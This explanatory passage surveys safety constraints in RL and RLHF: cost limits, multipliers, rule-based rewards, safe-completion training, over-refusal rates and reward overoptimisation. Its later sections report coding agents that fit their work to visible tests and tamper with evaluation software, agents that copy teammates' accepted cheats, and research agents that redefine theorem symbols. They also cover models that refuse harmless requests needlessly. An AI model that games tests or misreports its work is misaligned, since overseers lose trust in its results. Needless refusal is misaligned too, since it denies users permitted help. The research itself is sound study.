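Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that human comparisons collected without precise instructions to annotators can make a model overly cautious or judgmental. Developers may also have to collect new labels whenever they change their safety policy.

Their method at OpenAI uses written rules instead, such as one that refusals should not be judgmental. A language model grades each answer against the rules, and training adds the grades to the ordinary reward:

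R(x, y) = R_RM(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + wₙφₙ(x, y)

R_RM is the learned reward, φᵢ is the grade for one rule or combination of rules, and wᵢ is its weight. The developers fit the weights to a small set of ranked answers before reinforcement learning. If the policy changes, they can rewrite a rule and fit the weights again.

Mu and colleagues report an F1 score of 97.1 for a model trained with rule-based rewards, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety feedback. The F1 score combines the rates of avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding needless refusals, and it is high only if both are high. A model that never answered unsafely but refused 15 per cent of harmless requests would score about 92. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has used the method since it launched GPT-4.

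A large enough helpfulness reward can outweigh the rules, as in any weighted sum. Developers therefore need to check the weights whenever they retrain the reward model, or limit the range of that model's output, as Nayebi does.

### A cost limit with an adjustable multiplier

Safe RLHF (Dai et al.) maximises average reward while keeping average cost at or below zero. Its cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones. The method updates the multiplier λ by the usual rule, using a moving average of recent costs as the measured cost.

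Each policy update divides the combined score by 1 + λ:

(r − λc) / (1 + λ)

The cost has half the influence when λ is 1 and 90 per cent when λ is 9, but the updates do not grow with λ. Dai and colleagues also split the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the cost, so after the division by 1 + λ, the penalty's strength does not depend on λ.

A limit of zero still allows answers with positive costs, because negative costs can offset them. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 each offset one with a cost of 9. This could not happen with the courier robot, because no trip can have fewer than zero collisions.

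The method still cut the share of answers that human labellers judged harmful on the team's evaluation prompts, from 53.08 per cent for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45 per cent after three rounds of training.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* criticises how Safe RLHF trains its cost model, which learns from both rankings of answers by harm and labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Even when two answers are both safe, the ranking pushes one cost above the other, which can raise a safe answer's cost above zero. The rankings can also outnumber the labels, since five answers have five labels but ten pairs to rank.

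In a test on 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF dataset, the original cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. A replacement trained only on safe and unsafe labels flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones.

### A constant penalty in place of the multiplier

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a constant λ and maximises

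J_R(π) − λ · max(0, J_C(π) − d)

Unlike the weighted reward r − λc, this objective has no penalty while the average cost is within the limit. In the courier example, no λ in the weighted reward made the one-third mixture the only best policy, but every λ above 44.4 does under the new penalty. Taking the short route more often than the limit allows gains 4 reward per extra trip but adds 0.09λ in penalty, and taking it less often loses reward without reducing the penalty. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not rule this out, because the penalty depends on the whole policy's average cost and cannot be written as a reward for each action.

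According to the paper's theorem, the best policy under this objective has an average cost of at most d + ε and a reward at least as high as the constrained optimum's. This holds if every reward lies between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε.

The proof is by contradiction. If the policy exceeded the limit by more than ε, its penalty would be greater than R_max, so its total score would be negative. The constrained optimum has no penalty, so it would score higher as long as its average reward is at least zero. But the theorem allows negative rewards, so that average could be below zero. Covering this case would require λ to be at least 2R_max/ε.

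The guarantee is also too loose for the settings in the paper. Training used λ = 20 and clipped reward scores at 50. If 50 is R_max, the theorem allows the average cost to exceed the limit by 2.5, or by 5 after the correction for negative rewards. The cost model's scores run only from 0 to 1, so neither bound constrains the average cost. The paper acknowledges that its moderate λ was chosen without using R_max.

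The penalty can work much better than this bound suggests. With λ = 50, the theorem would allow the courier 0.2 extra collisions per trip, but its best policy has none. If the policy can be any mixture of behaviours, any λ above the correct multiplier for the constrained problem is enough. Designers do not know this multiplier in advance, so they still have to guess, but in theory guessing too high does no harm.

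The reported experiments do not fit this theory well. With λ fixed at 30, every answer scored as safe but many became much less helpful, possibly because the penalty never switched off. The paper lists cost limits of −0.4 and −0.5, which an average of scores between 0 and 1 cannot meet. With those limits, the method would be an ordinary weighted sum. The minus signs may only reflect a different convention in the code, but limits of 0.4 and 0.5 would be very permissive for an estimated probability of harm.

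The claim to be "certifiable" is therefore too strong. Even a valid bound would apply only to the average score from a learned cost model, and the theorem assumes the best policy, which ordinary training may not find.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. The researchers trained four models with each combination of cost model and objective, then asked people to judge the models' answers to the 200 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a public test of resistance to jailbreaks.

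| Cost model | Objective | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Constant penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Constant penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Changing only the objective raised the share of safe answers by 10.5 percentage points, changing only the cost model raised it by 14, and changing both raised it by 34.5. Improving the cost model therefore mattered at least as much as improving how its scores were combined with the reward.

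### A safety test before release

A model can meet a cost limit on its training prompts by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this by setting aside some prompts for a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, has two steps:

1. Train the model with an adjustable multiplier under a stricter constraint, which requires the average cost plus a margin for uncertainty to stay within the limit.
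2. Calculate a high-confidence upper bound on the average cost of the model's answers to the reserved prompts. If the bound is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

For m test prompts, the upper bound is

average cost + t · (standard deviation) / √m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the accepted risk of error, δ. Suppose the limit is zero, δ is 0.1, the average cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. With 4,000 prompts, the bound is about −0.10 and the model passes. With 400 prompts, the same average gives a bound of 0.12, and the algorithm returns no model.

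Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large tests, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The guarantee would not hold if a developer kept retraining until a model passed the same test, since each attempt would be another chance to pass by luck. It also does not cover mistakes in the cost model.

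In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model by this standard, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. In a separate test, HC-RLHF met all five cost limits while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but the researchers trained each method only once per limit.

The extra caution did not appear to make answers less helpful. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 and less helpful on 30. It judged HC-RLHF's answer more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29.

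### Weighting answers after training

Developers can also apply the safety weight when the model answers a user, without changing the model. In the simplest version, the model writes several answers, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to set λ from a small sample of prompts. Its method, LARA, keeps the language model, reward model and cost model frozen.

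LARA relies on a formula for the best policy at any given λ:

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β)

The policy starts from the original model's probabilities and raises those of answers with high weighted scores. The average cost never increases as λ rises, so a binary search can find the λ that meets the cost limit.

The KL penalty removes the sudden switch between routes that made the courier hard to train. Suppose the courier has a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses each of its three options equally often. With λ fixed at about 52, it takes the short route on a third of its trips and the long route on nearly all the rest, averaging 0.04 collisions. Language models with a KL penalty can therefore meet an average limit with a single weight, but that weight is right only for one combination of reference model, reward model and β.

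On 1,024 test prompts, using the calibrated weight to choose among complete answers balanced helpfulness and safety better than any other method that left the model unchanged. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better still. Versions that applied the weighted score as the model chose each token did worse, and the theory does not guarantee that they stay within the cost limit.

Raising λ made answers score as safer but less helpful when dedicated reward and cost models judged them, but it barely changed the scores from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models, so it was probably giving something closer to one overall quality score. GPT-4's separate verdicts on the helpfulness and harmlessness of HC-RLHF may have the same weakness, so they are only modest evidence that the method improved both.

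### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models to decide from the user's request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that wording can easily defeat this. OpenAI's o3 model gave full calculations in reply to a neutrally worded question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a more suspiciously worded question seeking the same information.

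OpenAI trained GPT-5 to focus on the safety of its answer instead. Fine-tuning first taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, two reward models scored each final answer, and the reward was

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's written policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score h can be high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

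Multiplying the helpfulness score h by the safety score s does not enforce a strict safety constraint, although Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". The detailed explanation of car theft, with h = 1 and s = 0.6, gets a reward of 0.6, while the fully compliant overview, with h = 0.5 and s = 1, gets only 0.5. A safety score of zero makes the reward zero however helpful the response is, but at any higher score, greater helpfulness can make up for lower safety.

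The product does prevent high helpfulness from outweighing a very low safety score. Since h cannot exceed 1, an answer with s = 0.05 cannot receive a reward above 0.05, whereas with a plain sum a high h could raise its reward well above that.

The amount of risk the product allows depends on the safe alternatives. A fully helpful answer's reward equals its safety score, so it beats any fully safe answer whose helpfulness score is lower than that. If the only alternative were a bare refusal with h = 0.1, a fully helpful answer would need a safety score just over 0.1 to win. With the overview as an alternative, it would need a score above 0.5. Rewarding indirect help therefore also makes training safer, because it gives the model a good alternative to a risky answer.

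Squaring the safety score would make the rule stricter. The detailed explanation would then receive a reward of 0.36, which is lower than the overview's. Giving every violation a reward of zero would be stricter still, but the model would no longer learn that a minor violation is better than a severe one.

### Results of safe-completion training

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and the same amount of safety training, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in many other ways. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged pairs of answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

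| Human judgement | Controlled: refusal | Controlled: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other model in the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled comparison, the share of answers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe completions. GPT-5 Thinking's share was half that of o3.

An automatic grader also scored answers to about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. Safety stayed about the same on harmless and malicious prompts overall, but fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

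The unsafe answers that remained also tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader classed 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

In the controlled comparison, safe answers to malicious prompts gained more than one point on a four-point helpfulness scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest score and an answer with safety advice or a suitable alternative scores higher.

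These results support judging answers instead of requests, but they provide little evidence about the effect of multiplying the two scores. The safe-completion model differed in its fine-tuning examples as well as its reward, and Yuan and colleagues did not train a version that added the scores or limited the safety cost. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that it would previously have refused to give.

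### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers, so a fair test also needs harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest has 250 of these, along with 200 harmful ones. Human reviewers in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* judged that the paper's method handled 225 of the harmless prompts and 191 of the harmful ones correctly, compared with 221 and 179 for Safe RLHF. The two methods were almost equally good at avoiding needless refusals, even though Safe RLHF gave unsafe answers to 43 per cent of the JailbreakBench prompts and the paper's method to 8.5 per cent.

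Those failure rates cannot be compared with OpenAI's figures to rank the designs, because JailbreakBench consists entirely of attempts to obtain harmful answers, while OpenAI sampled ordinary ChatGPT traffic on sensitive topics. The models also differ greatly in size and ability. OpenAI's controlled comparison is the best evidence that one training method can reduce needless refusals without making answers less safe, because it covers harmless, dual-use and malicious prompts. On the harmless prompts, safe-completion training produced a small but statistically significant gain in helpfulness at about the same level of safety. But the automatic grader scored helpfulness only for answers it had already rated safe, so the two models' helpfulness scores cover somewhat different sets of answers.

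Jailbreaks are hard to train against partly because safety scores are less reliable for open-ended answers. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each open-ended prompt with versions that a program can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. It adds a term to the training objective that pulls the average score on the open-ended prompt towards the score on the checkable versions. The term encourages better answers when the open-ended score is lower, and discourages the answers given when it is higher, on the assumption that the model is exploiting the judge that scores them.

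The target has to stay fixed while this happens, because a penalty on the difference alone could also shrink the gap by making the model worse at the multiple-choice questions. The method improved consistency on unfamiliar kinds of prompt by 33.49 per cent across tests of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. But it could hold back a model that really is better at open-ended answers than at multiple-choice questions, because the added term affects real skill and an inflated score in the same way.

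## Does a fixed safety term contain errors in the task reward?

A correct safety cost with an enforced limit prevents some of the damage that a flawed task reward can cause. It keeps the harm it measures within the limit, however wrong the reward is, but it does not stop the flawed reward from making the agent do the task badly.

### The containment argument

A policy π is permitted if its expected cost J_C(π) is at most the limit d. This condition depends on the environment, the cost function and the limit, but not on the task reward. An error in the reward can therefore change which permitted policy the agent prefers, but it cannot make a forbidden policy permitted. If the cost function is correct and training enforces the limit, the expected cost is at most d for any task reward.

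A fixed weight on collisions does not contain errors in the task reward the way a fixed limit does. Suppose a retrained reward model overrates the courier's short route at 20 instead of 10. With λ fixed at 100, the short route's penalized score rises from 0 to 10, while the long route's stays at 5. The best policy therefore switches from the long route to the short one, and collisions rise from 0.01 to 0.10 per trip. Under a limit of 0.04, the best policy still takes the short route on one third of trips, although the multiplier has to rise from 44.4 to 155.6.

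The same error can still cause harm before the multiplier has grown large enough to offset it. With the step size of 100 used earlier, the courier has 1,560 collisions above the limit before it leaves the short route, instead of 480. A shield that does not depend on the reward avoids this problem because it blocks the same actions from the first trip onward.

### Parcels at the wrong door

Now suppose the reward model scores deliveries from a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep and cannot distinguish one doorstep from another. The courier learns that it can leave parcels at a house near the depot and still be rewarded.

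| Option | Learned reward | True value | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Long route | 6 | 6 | 0.01 |
| Wrong door | 10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the courier always uses the wrong door, it earns the highest possible learned reward and meets every constraint, with only a quarter of the collisions that the limit allows. But the true value of its work is 0 per trip, compared with 7.33 for the best policy under the true reward.

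This optimum is not unique. The short route also has a learned reward of 10, so the courier could take it on up to a third of trips without losing any learned reward, for a true value of up to 3.33. But any multiplier above zero breaks the tie in favour of the wrong door, which causes fewer collisions, so the safety term makes the outcome worse here.

Changing the limit does not make the courier take the long route again. The wrong door has the same collision probability and a higher learned reward, so the courier prefers it at every limit above zero. At a limit of zero, the courier stays at the depot.

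### Costs that measure the reward's error

A cost can protect the task from errors in the learned reward if it measures the gap between that reward and the true value. If each parcel left at the wrong door had a cost of 10, the learned reward would always equal the true value plus the cost. Capping the cost would then cap how far the true value could fall below the learned reward.

Osei proves an identity of this kind for the cleaning robot described earlier. The robot can make a piece of dirt disappear from the sensor in three ways: deliver it to the bin, cover it with a rug, or pick it up and still be carrying it when the run ends. The cost is 1 for each of the last two. Over any run, therefore,

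gain in sensor score = pieces delivered + total cost

If a hard cap limits the total cost to K, the number of pieces the robot delivers is at least the gain in its sensor score minus K.

Osei tested a fixed penalty but not a hard cap. The penalised robot delivered two of the four pieces of dirt, whereas the original robot delivered none, and both finished with a sensor score of 23. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the penalised robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and drew half of each training batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The penalised robot must also have picked up one piece and never delivered it, because its reported total cost is 1 with no use of the rug. This contradicts Osei's description of the robot's final policy as free of both concealment and abandonment.

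The identity holds only because the designer listed every way to fool the sensor. The courier robot's owner would have to learn that the robot might use the wrong door before adding a cost for it, and could then correct the reward model instead.

### Reward hacking within a cost limit

An ordinary safety limit cannot contain errors in the task reward. Under the formal definition of reward hacking from Skalse and colleagues, the courier's learned and true rewards are hackable because they rank the long route and the wrong door in opposite orders. The learned reward is 10 for the wrong door and 6 for the long route, while the true reward is 0 and 6, respectively. Both options are within the safety limit, so the rewards remain hackable when the limit is applied.

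Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, not only to the set of all policies. A set meets this condition if it includes some policy and every policy that can be reached by a small enough change to that policy's action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them ranks all the policies equal.

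Like Skalse and Abate's proof, this one relies on the linearity of expected return, which means that policies with equal return lie on flat, parallel surfaces. If the surfaces for one reward are not parallel to those for the other, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. In an open set of policies, that change can be made without leaving the set.

The policies that satisfy a cost limit usually include an open set. If one policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit, so do all policies close enough to it, and the theorem applies to them. The theorem also applies after ruling out policies with a low learned reward or requiring the agent to be nearly deterministic, because Skalse and colleagues prove that the remaining policies include an open set in both cases.

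On a finite list of policies, such as the cleaning plans described earlier, every reward forms an unhackable pair with at least one other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. But a small change in what people value can make such a pair hackable. Suppose the robot gets the same reward for each room, while the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. These two rewards are unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, they become hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

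Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts every reversal, including tiny ones and ones that training would never find. *Correlated Proxies* offers a narrower definition based on an existing policy. The learned reward must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the learned reward earns less true reward than the existing policy did. Suppose the courier currently splits its days between the long route and the depot. The two rewards agree perfectly on those days, and the average true value is 3. If the courier switches to the wrong door and earns 0, it is hacking its reward by this definition too.

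### Misspecified rewards and more capable agents

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested agents of varying ability on nine misspecified rewards, using simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied ability mainly by enlarging the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude, but also by changing training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

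More capable agents often earned more of the misspecified reward and less of the true one. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, including the highway car that stopped on its ramp, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once it passed some level of ability. Such jumps make it hard for designers to predict how a more capable agent will behave from tests of a weak one.

In two of the other cases, the reward left out a drawback of the learned policy. In the pandemic simulation, the reward covered public health and the economy but not politics. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of strain, which produced good health and economic results but would have been unpopular. In the glucose simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk by giving more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment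 cost more than the smaller network's.

A separate limit on spending or political cost could have contained those two errors if the designers had thought to include one. A collision limit would not have helped with the highway error, because a car that stays on the ramp rarely hits anything. Pan and colleagues did not test constraints. They tried to detect bad policies by comparing each one's actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector performed near or below chance on at least one of five tasks.

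### Over-optimised reward models

Language models show the same problem when they train against a learned reward for too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to avoid paying for vast numbers of human judgements. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

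The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d stand for the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, rather than for a cost limit. When the system wrote n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and when they used reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

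Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more. The 1.2 and 6 billion parameter versions reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This differs from the pattern in Pan and colleagues' simulations, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

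A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, acted much like stopping training early. The policy stopped sooner along the curve, but its gold score at any given distance was no higher. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds, a KL penalty helps only when it stops the policy near the peak, and designers need some access to the true objective to know where the peak is.

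*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall has since appeared in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A limit on harmful content would not prevent the fall, because a harmless answer can have a higher proxy score than a better answer.

### Limits on the reward scores

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) constrained the task rewards themselves. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether both replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used the average of six other automatic measures of wording and variety as a stand-in for the true objective.

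They call the score at which a reward stops being a useful guide its proxy point. To find these points, they trained agents on one reward at a time and recorded where the evaluation score peaked. Because the two rewards are correlated, they also fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards and took its highest point. The targets in their experiments were 0.23 for wording and 0.48 for intent.

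| Version | What training maximises | Requirement on the two reward scores |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Closeness to the original model | At or above their targets |
| Exact target | Closeness to the original model | Equal to their targets |
| Maximum | Weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL limit | At or below their targets |

A separate multiplier enforces each requirement. In the exact-target version, a multiplier can become negative, so training can lower a reward score as well as raise it.

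The exact-target and minimum versions achieved the best evaluation scores, ahead of ordinary training with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair because Moskovitz and colleagues chose the best fixed weights from ten runs, the same number they used to locate the proxy points. The exact-target version also maintained its performance better when training lasted three times as long. The maximum version did less well, which they attribute to unstable training. Setting the targets 10 per cent too high or too low reduced performance.

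Closeness to the original policy matters in the courier example because a cap on learned reward alone would not stop the robot from using the wrong door. The robot could reach an average learned reward of 7.33 by leaving parcels there on 73 per cent of days and staying at the depot on the rest.

Suppose instead that the robot's original policy takes the long route on 90 per cent of trips, the short route on 9 per cent and the wrong door on 1 per cent. Among policies with an average learned reward of 7.33, the one closest to this policy in KL divergence uses the wrong door on only 3.3 per cent of trips. It has a true value of 7.0 and 0.037 collisions per trip. If the owner raised the learned reward target to 10 and kept the collision limit, the robot would use the wrong door on two-thirds of trips and the true value would fall to 3.33.

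The owner therefore needs a good original policy and a good target. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to the true objective. One version adjusted the targets during a single training run, which saved a lot of computation, but it still had to query the evaluation score. They chose that score because over-optimisation occurred with it, not because it matches human judgement, so their results are a demonstration on a small problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single learned reward model and used it as a baseline.

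Keeping an agent close to trusted behaviour can also prevent it from finding better behaviour. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found in its tests that agents trained with this kind of objective often could not both avoid reward hacking and learn the best policy.

### Constraints and penalties in recent language models

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test of a constraint in *IR³*. They start with a language model that has already learned to exploit its reward, and train a new network to reconstruct the reward from the model's behaviour. They then split the reconstructed reward into separate features and use about 100 to 500 examples of known hacks to find the features that are unusually active in them. In one setting, these features included padding and unnecessary caveats.

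Once the suspect features have their own score, designers can treat it as a cost. Beigi and colleagues compared several ways of retraining the model.

| Training method | Proxy score minus gold score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Suspect features removed from the reward | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Fixed penalty on suspect features | 0.41 | 8.2% |
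| Limit on suspect features, adjustable multiplier | 0.45 | 8.8% |

The limit worked about as well as the fixed penalty, and both did much better than a general KL penalty. Identifying the right features therefore mattered more than choosing between a limit and a penalty. Neither method covers a hack that is absent from the examples, and both repair the model only after it has learned to hack.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests a flat penalty for cheating on number puzzles. The model can cheat only by editing a file that it should leave alone. A program can detect every case by comparing the files, so tampering is as easy to measure as a collision at the courier's bumper. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) instead restricts the direction of each training update, using directions learned from clean examples, and reports that this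 delays hacking.

Agents cheat in more ways on real software tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that coding agents fitted their work to the visible tests in 30 per cent of runs and tampered with the evaluation software in about 8 per cent, although the researchers had already closed loopholes in the environment. The pass rate was 52 per cent for the first kind of run and 41 per cent for the second, compared with 60 per cent overall. The researchers also added a monitor that penalises suspicious behaviour during training.

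This fits a distinction that Dharna and colleagues draw between two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the reward itself is wrong, and designers have to change what they reward. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment has loopholes, so designers can fix bugs or enforce constraints that they had left unstated. A ban on editing test files addresses the second kind. The courier's wrong door is an example of the first, although the boundary is fuzzy because the owner could also forbid the robot to approach that house.

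A hand-written reward can still contain the first kind of error. *LIFT* (2026) describes a model trained on a fixed program that checks whether answers follow formatting and wording instructions, but not whether they address the question. Median answer length fell from 114 words to 18, and by then 38 per cent of answers scored highly with fewer than 30 words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each term added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

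None of these studies combines a separate, fixed safety limit with a misspecified task reward and measures both the harm and the true task value. A constraint contains the harm by definition, but these experiments do not show how much task value such a design would lose in practice.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A limit also applies only to the conditions in which designers measure the cost, and those conditions change when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models, and further tests on open models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass it only by doing something the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit code that failed the test or report the fault.

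Agents based on the main model cheated in 7 per cent of cases when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of earlier work. When the record showed only honest work, 4 per cent cheated, but 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

An AI reviewer blocked bad results but left the methods visible to other agents, and cheating still spread. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent with these warnings and 30 per cent when the honest agents were silent.

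The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case, in which one of 100 research agents at Google DeepMind found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

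Vaid tested labels, reviewers and warnings on models with fixed weights, but did not test a training constraint. The results still show a weakness in how designers might check such a constraint. A model that cheats in 7 per cent of cases when working alone would pass a limit of 10 per cent, then cheat in more than 90 per cent of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of others, and a test of a cost limit would need to do the same.

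## What happens when the safety term itself is wrong?

A cost limit restricts only the harm that the cost measures. If the cost leaves out a danger or measures the wrong thing, an agent can stay within its limit and still do serious damage. Safety therefore depends heavily on how people write the cost and whether anyone checks it before training.

### Limits stated as frequencies

A designer using penalties has to guess how large each one should be. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer state how often an event may happen instead. Each cost is an indicator, worth 1 on any step where the event happens and 0 otherwise. The average cost is therefore the share of steps on which the event happens, so a limit of 0.01 on standing in lava allows it on at most 1 per cent of steps. To require an event rather than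 limit it, the designer swaps the ones and zeros.

They first showed how badly guessing the penalty weights can work. In a small video-game arena, an agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, the agent met it at every weight. With the marker and lava requirements together, only two of the 49 combinations of weights produced an agent that met both and also did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did, though a finer grid might have found a few.

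When Roy and colleagues imposed one requirement at a time, adjustable multipliers got the agent to meet each one. With five requirements at once, the agent obeyed them all but never learned to reach the goal. They fixed this by adding a constraint that the agent reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes, and by letting that constraint's multiplier raise the weight on the ordinary task reward. The agent then met every requirement and did the task. The method also worked with four requirements on a much larger map.

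A frequency does not reflect how bad each event is. If it is averaged over steps, an agent can also lower it without spending any less time in danger. An agent that spends 2 of its 100 steps in lava can halve its rate by wandering on safe ground for another 100 steps. The courier's limit avoids this because it counts collisions per trip.

### Crashing or staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks that designers can run on a reward or cost function before training. Four expose definite faults, such as a reward that ranks two outcomes in the wrong order, and the other four reveal warning signs, such as a consideration that the function omits or counts twice. They applied the checks to published research on self-driving cars, reviewing 19 papers and studying ten in detail.

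One check compares the score of a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the score of a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both scores, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher.

A second check measures how much risk a reward accepts. It looks for the probability of success, p, at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

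G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip scores 100 if it succeeds, −100 if it ends in a crash halfway and 0 if the car never leaves. Then p is one half, and the reward approves of driving even if the car crashes once every 15 kilometres. To demand 500,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be about 5 million.

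None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, a car could be acceptable while crashing about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate such drivers do. One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less, and the estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but the gap is large enough that neither caveat changes the conclusion.

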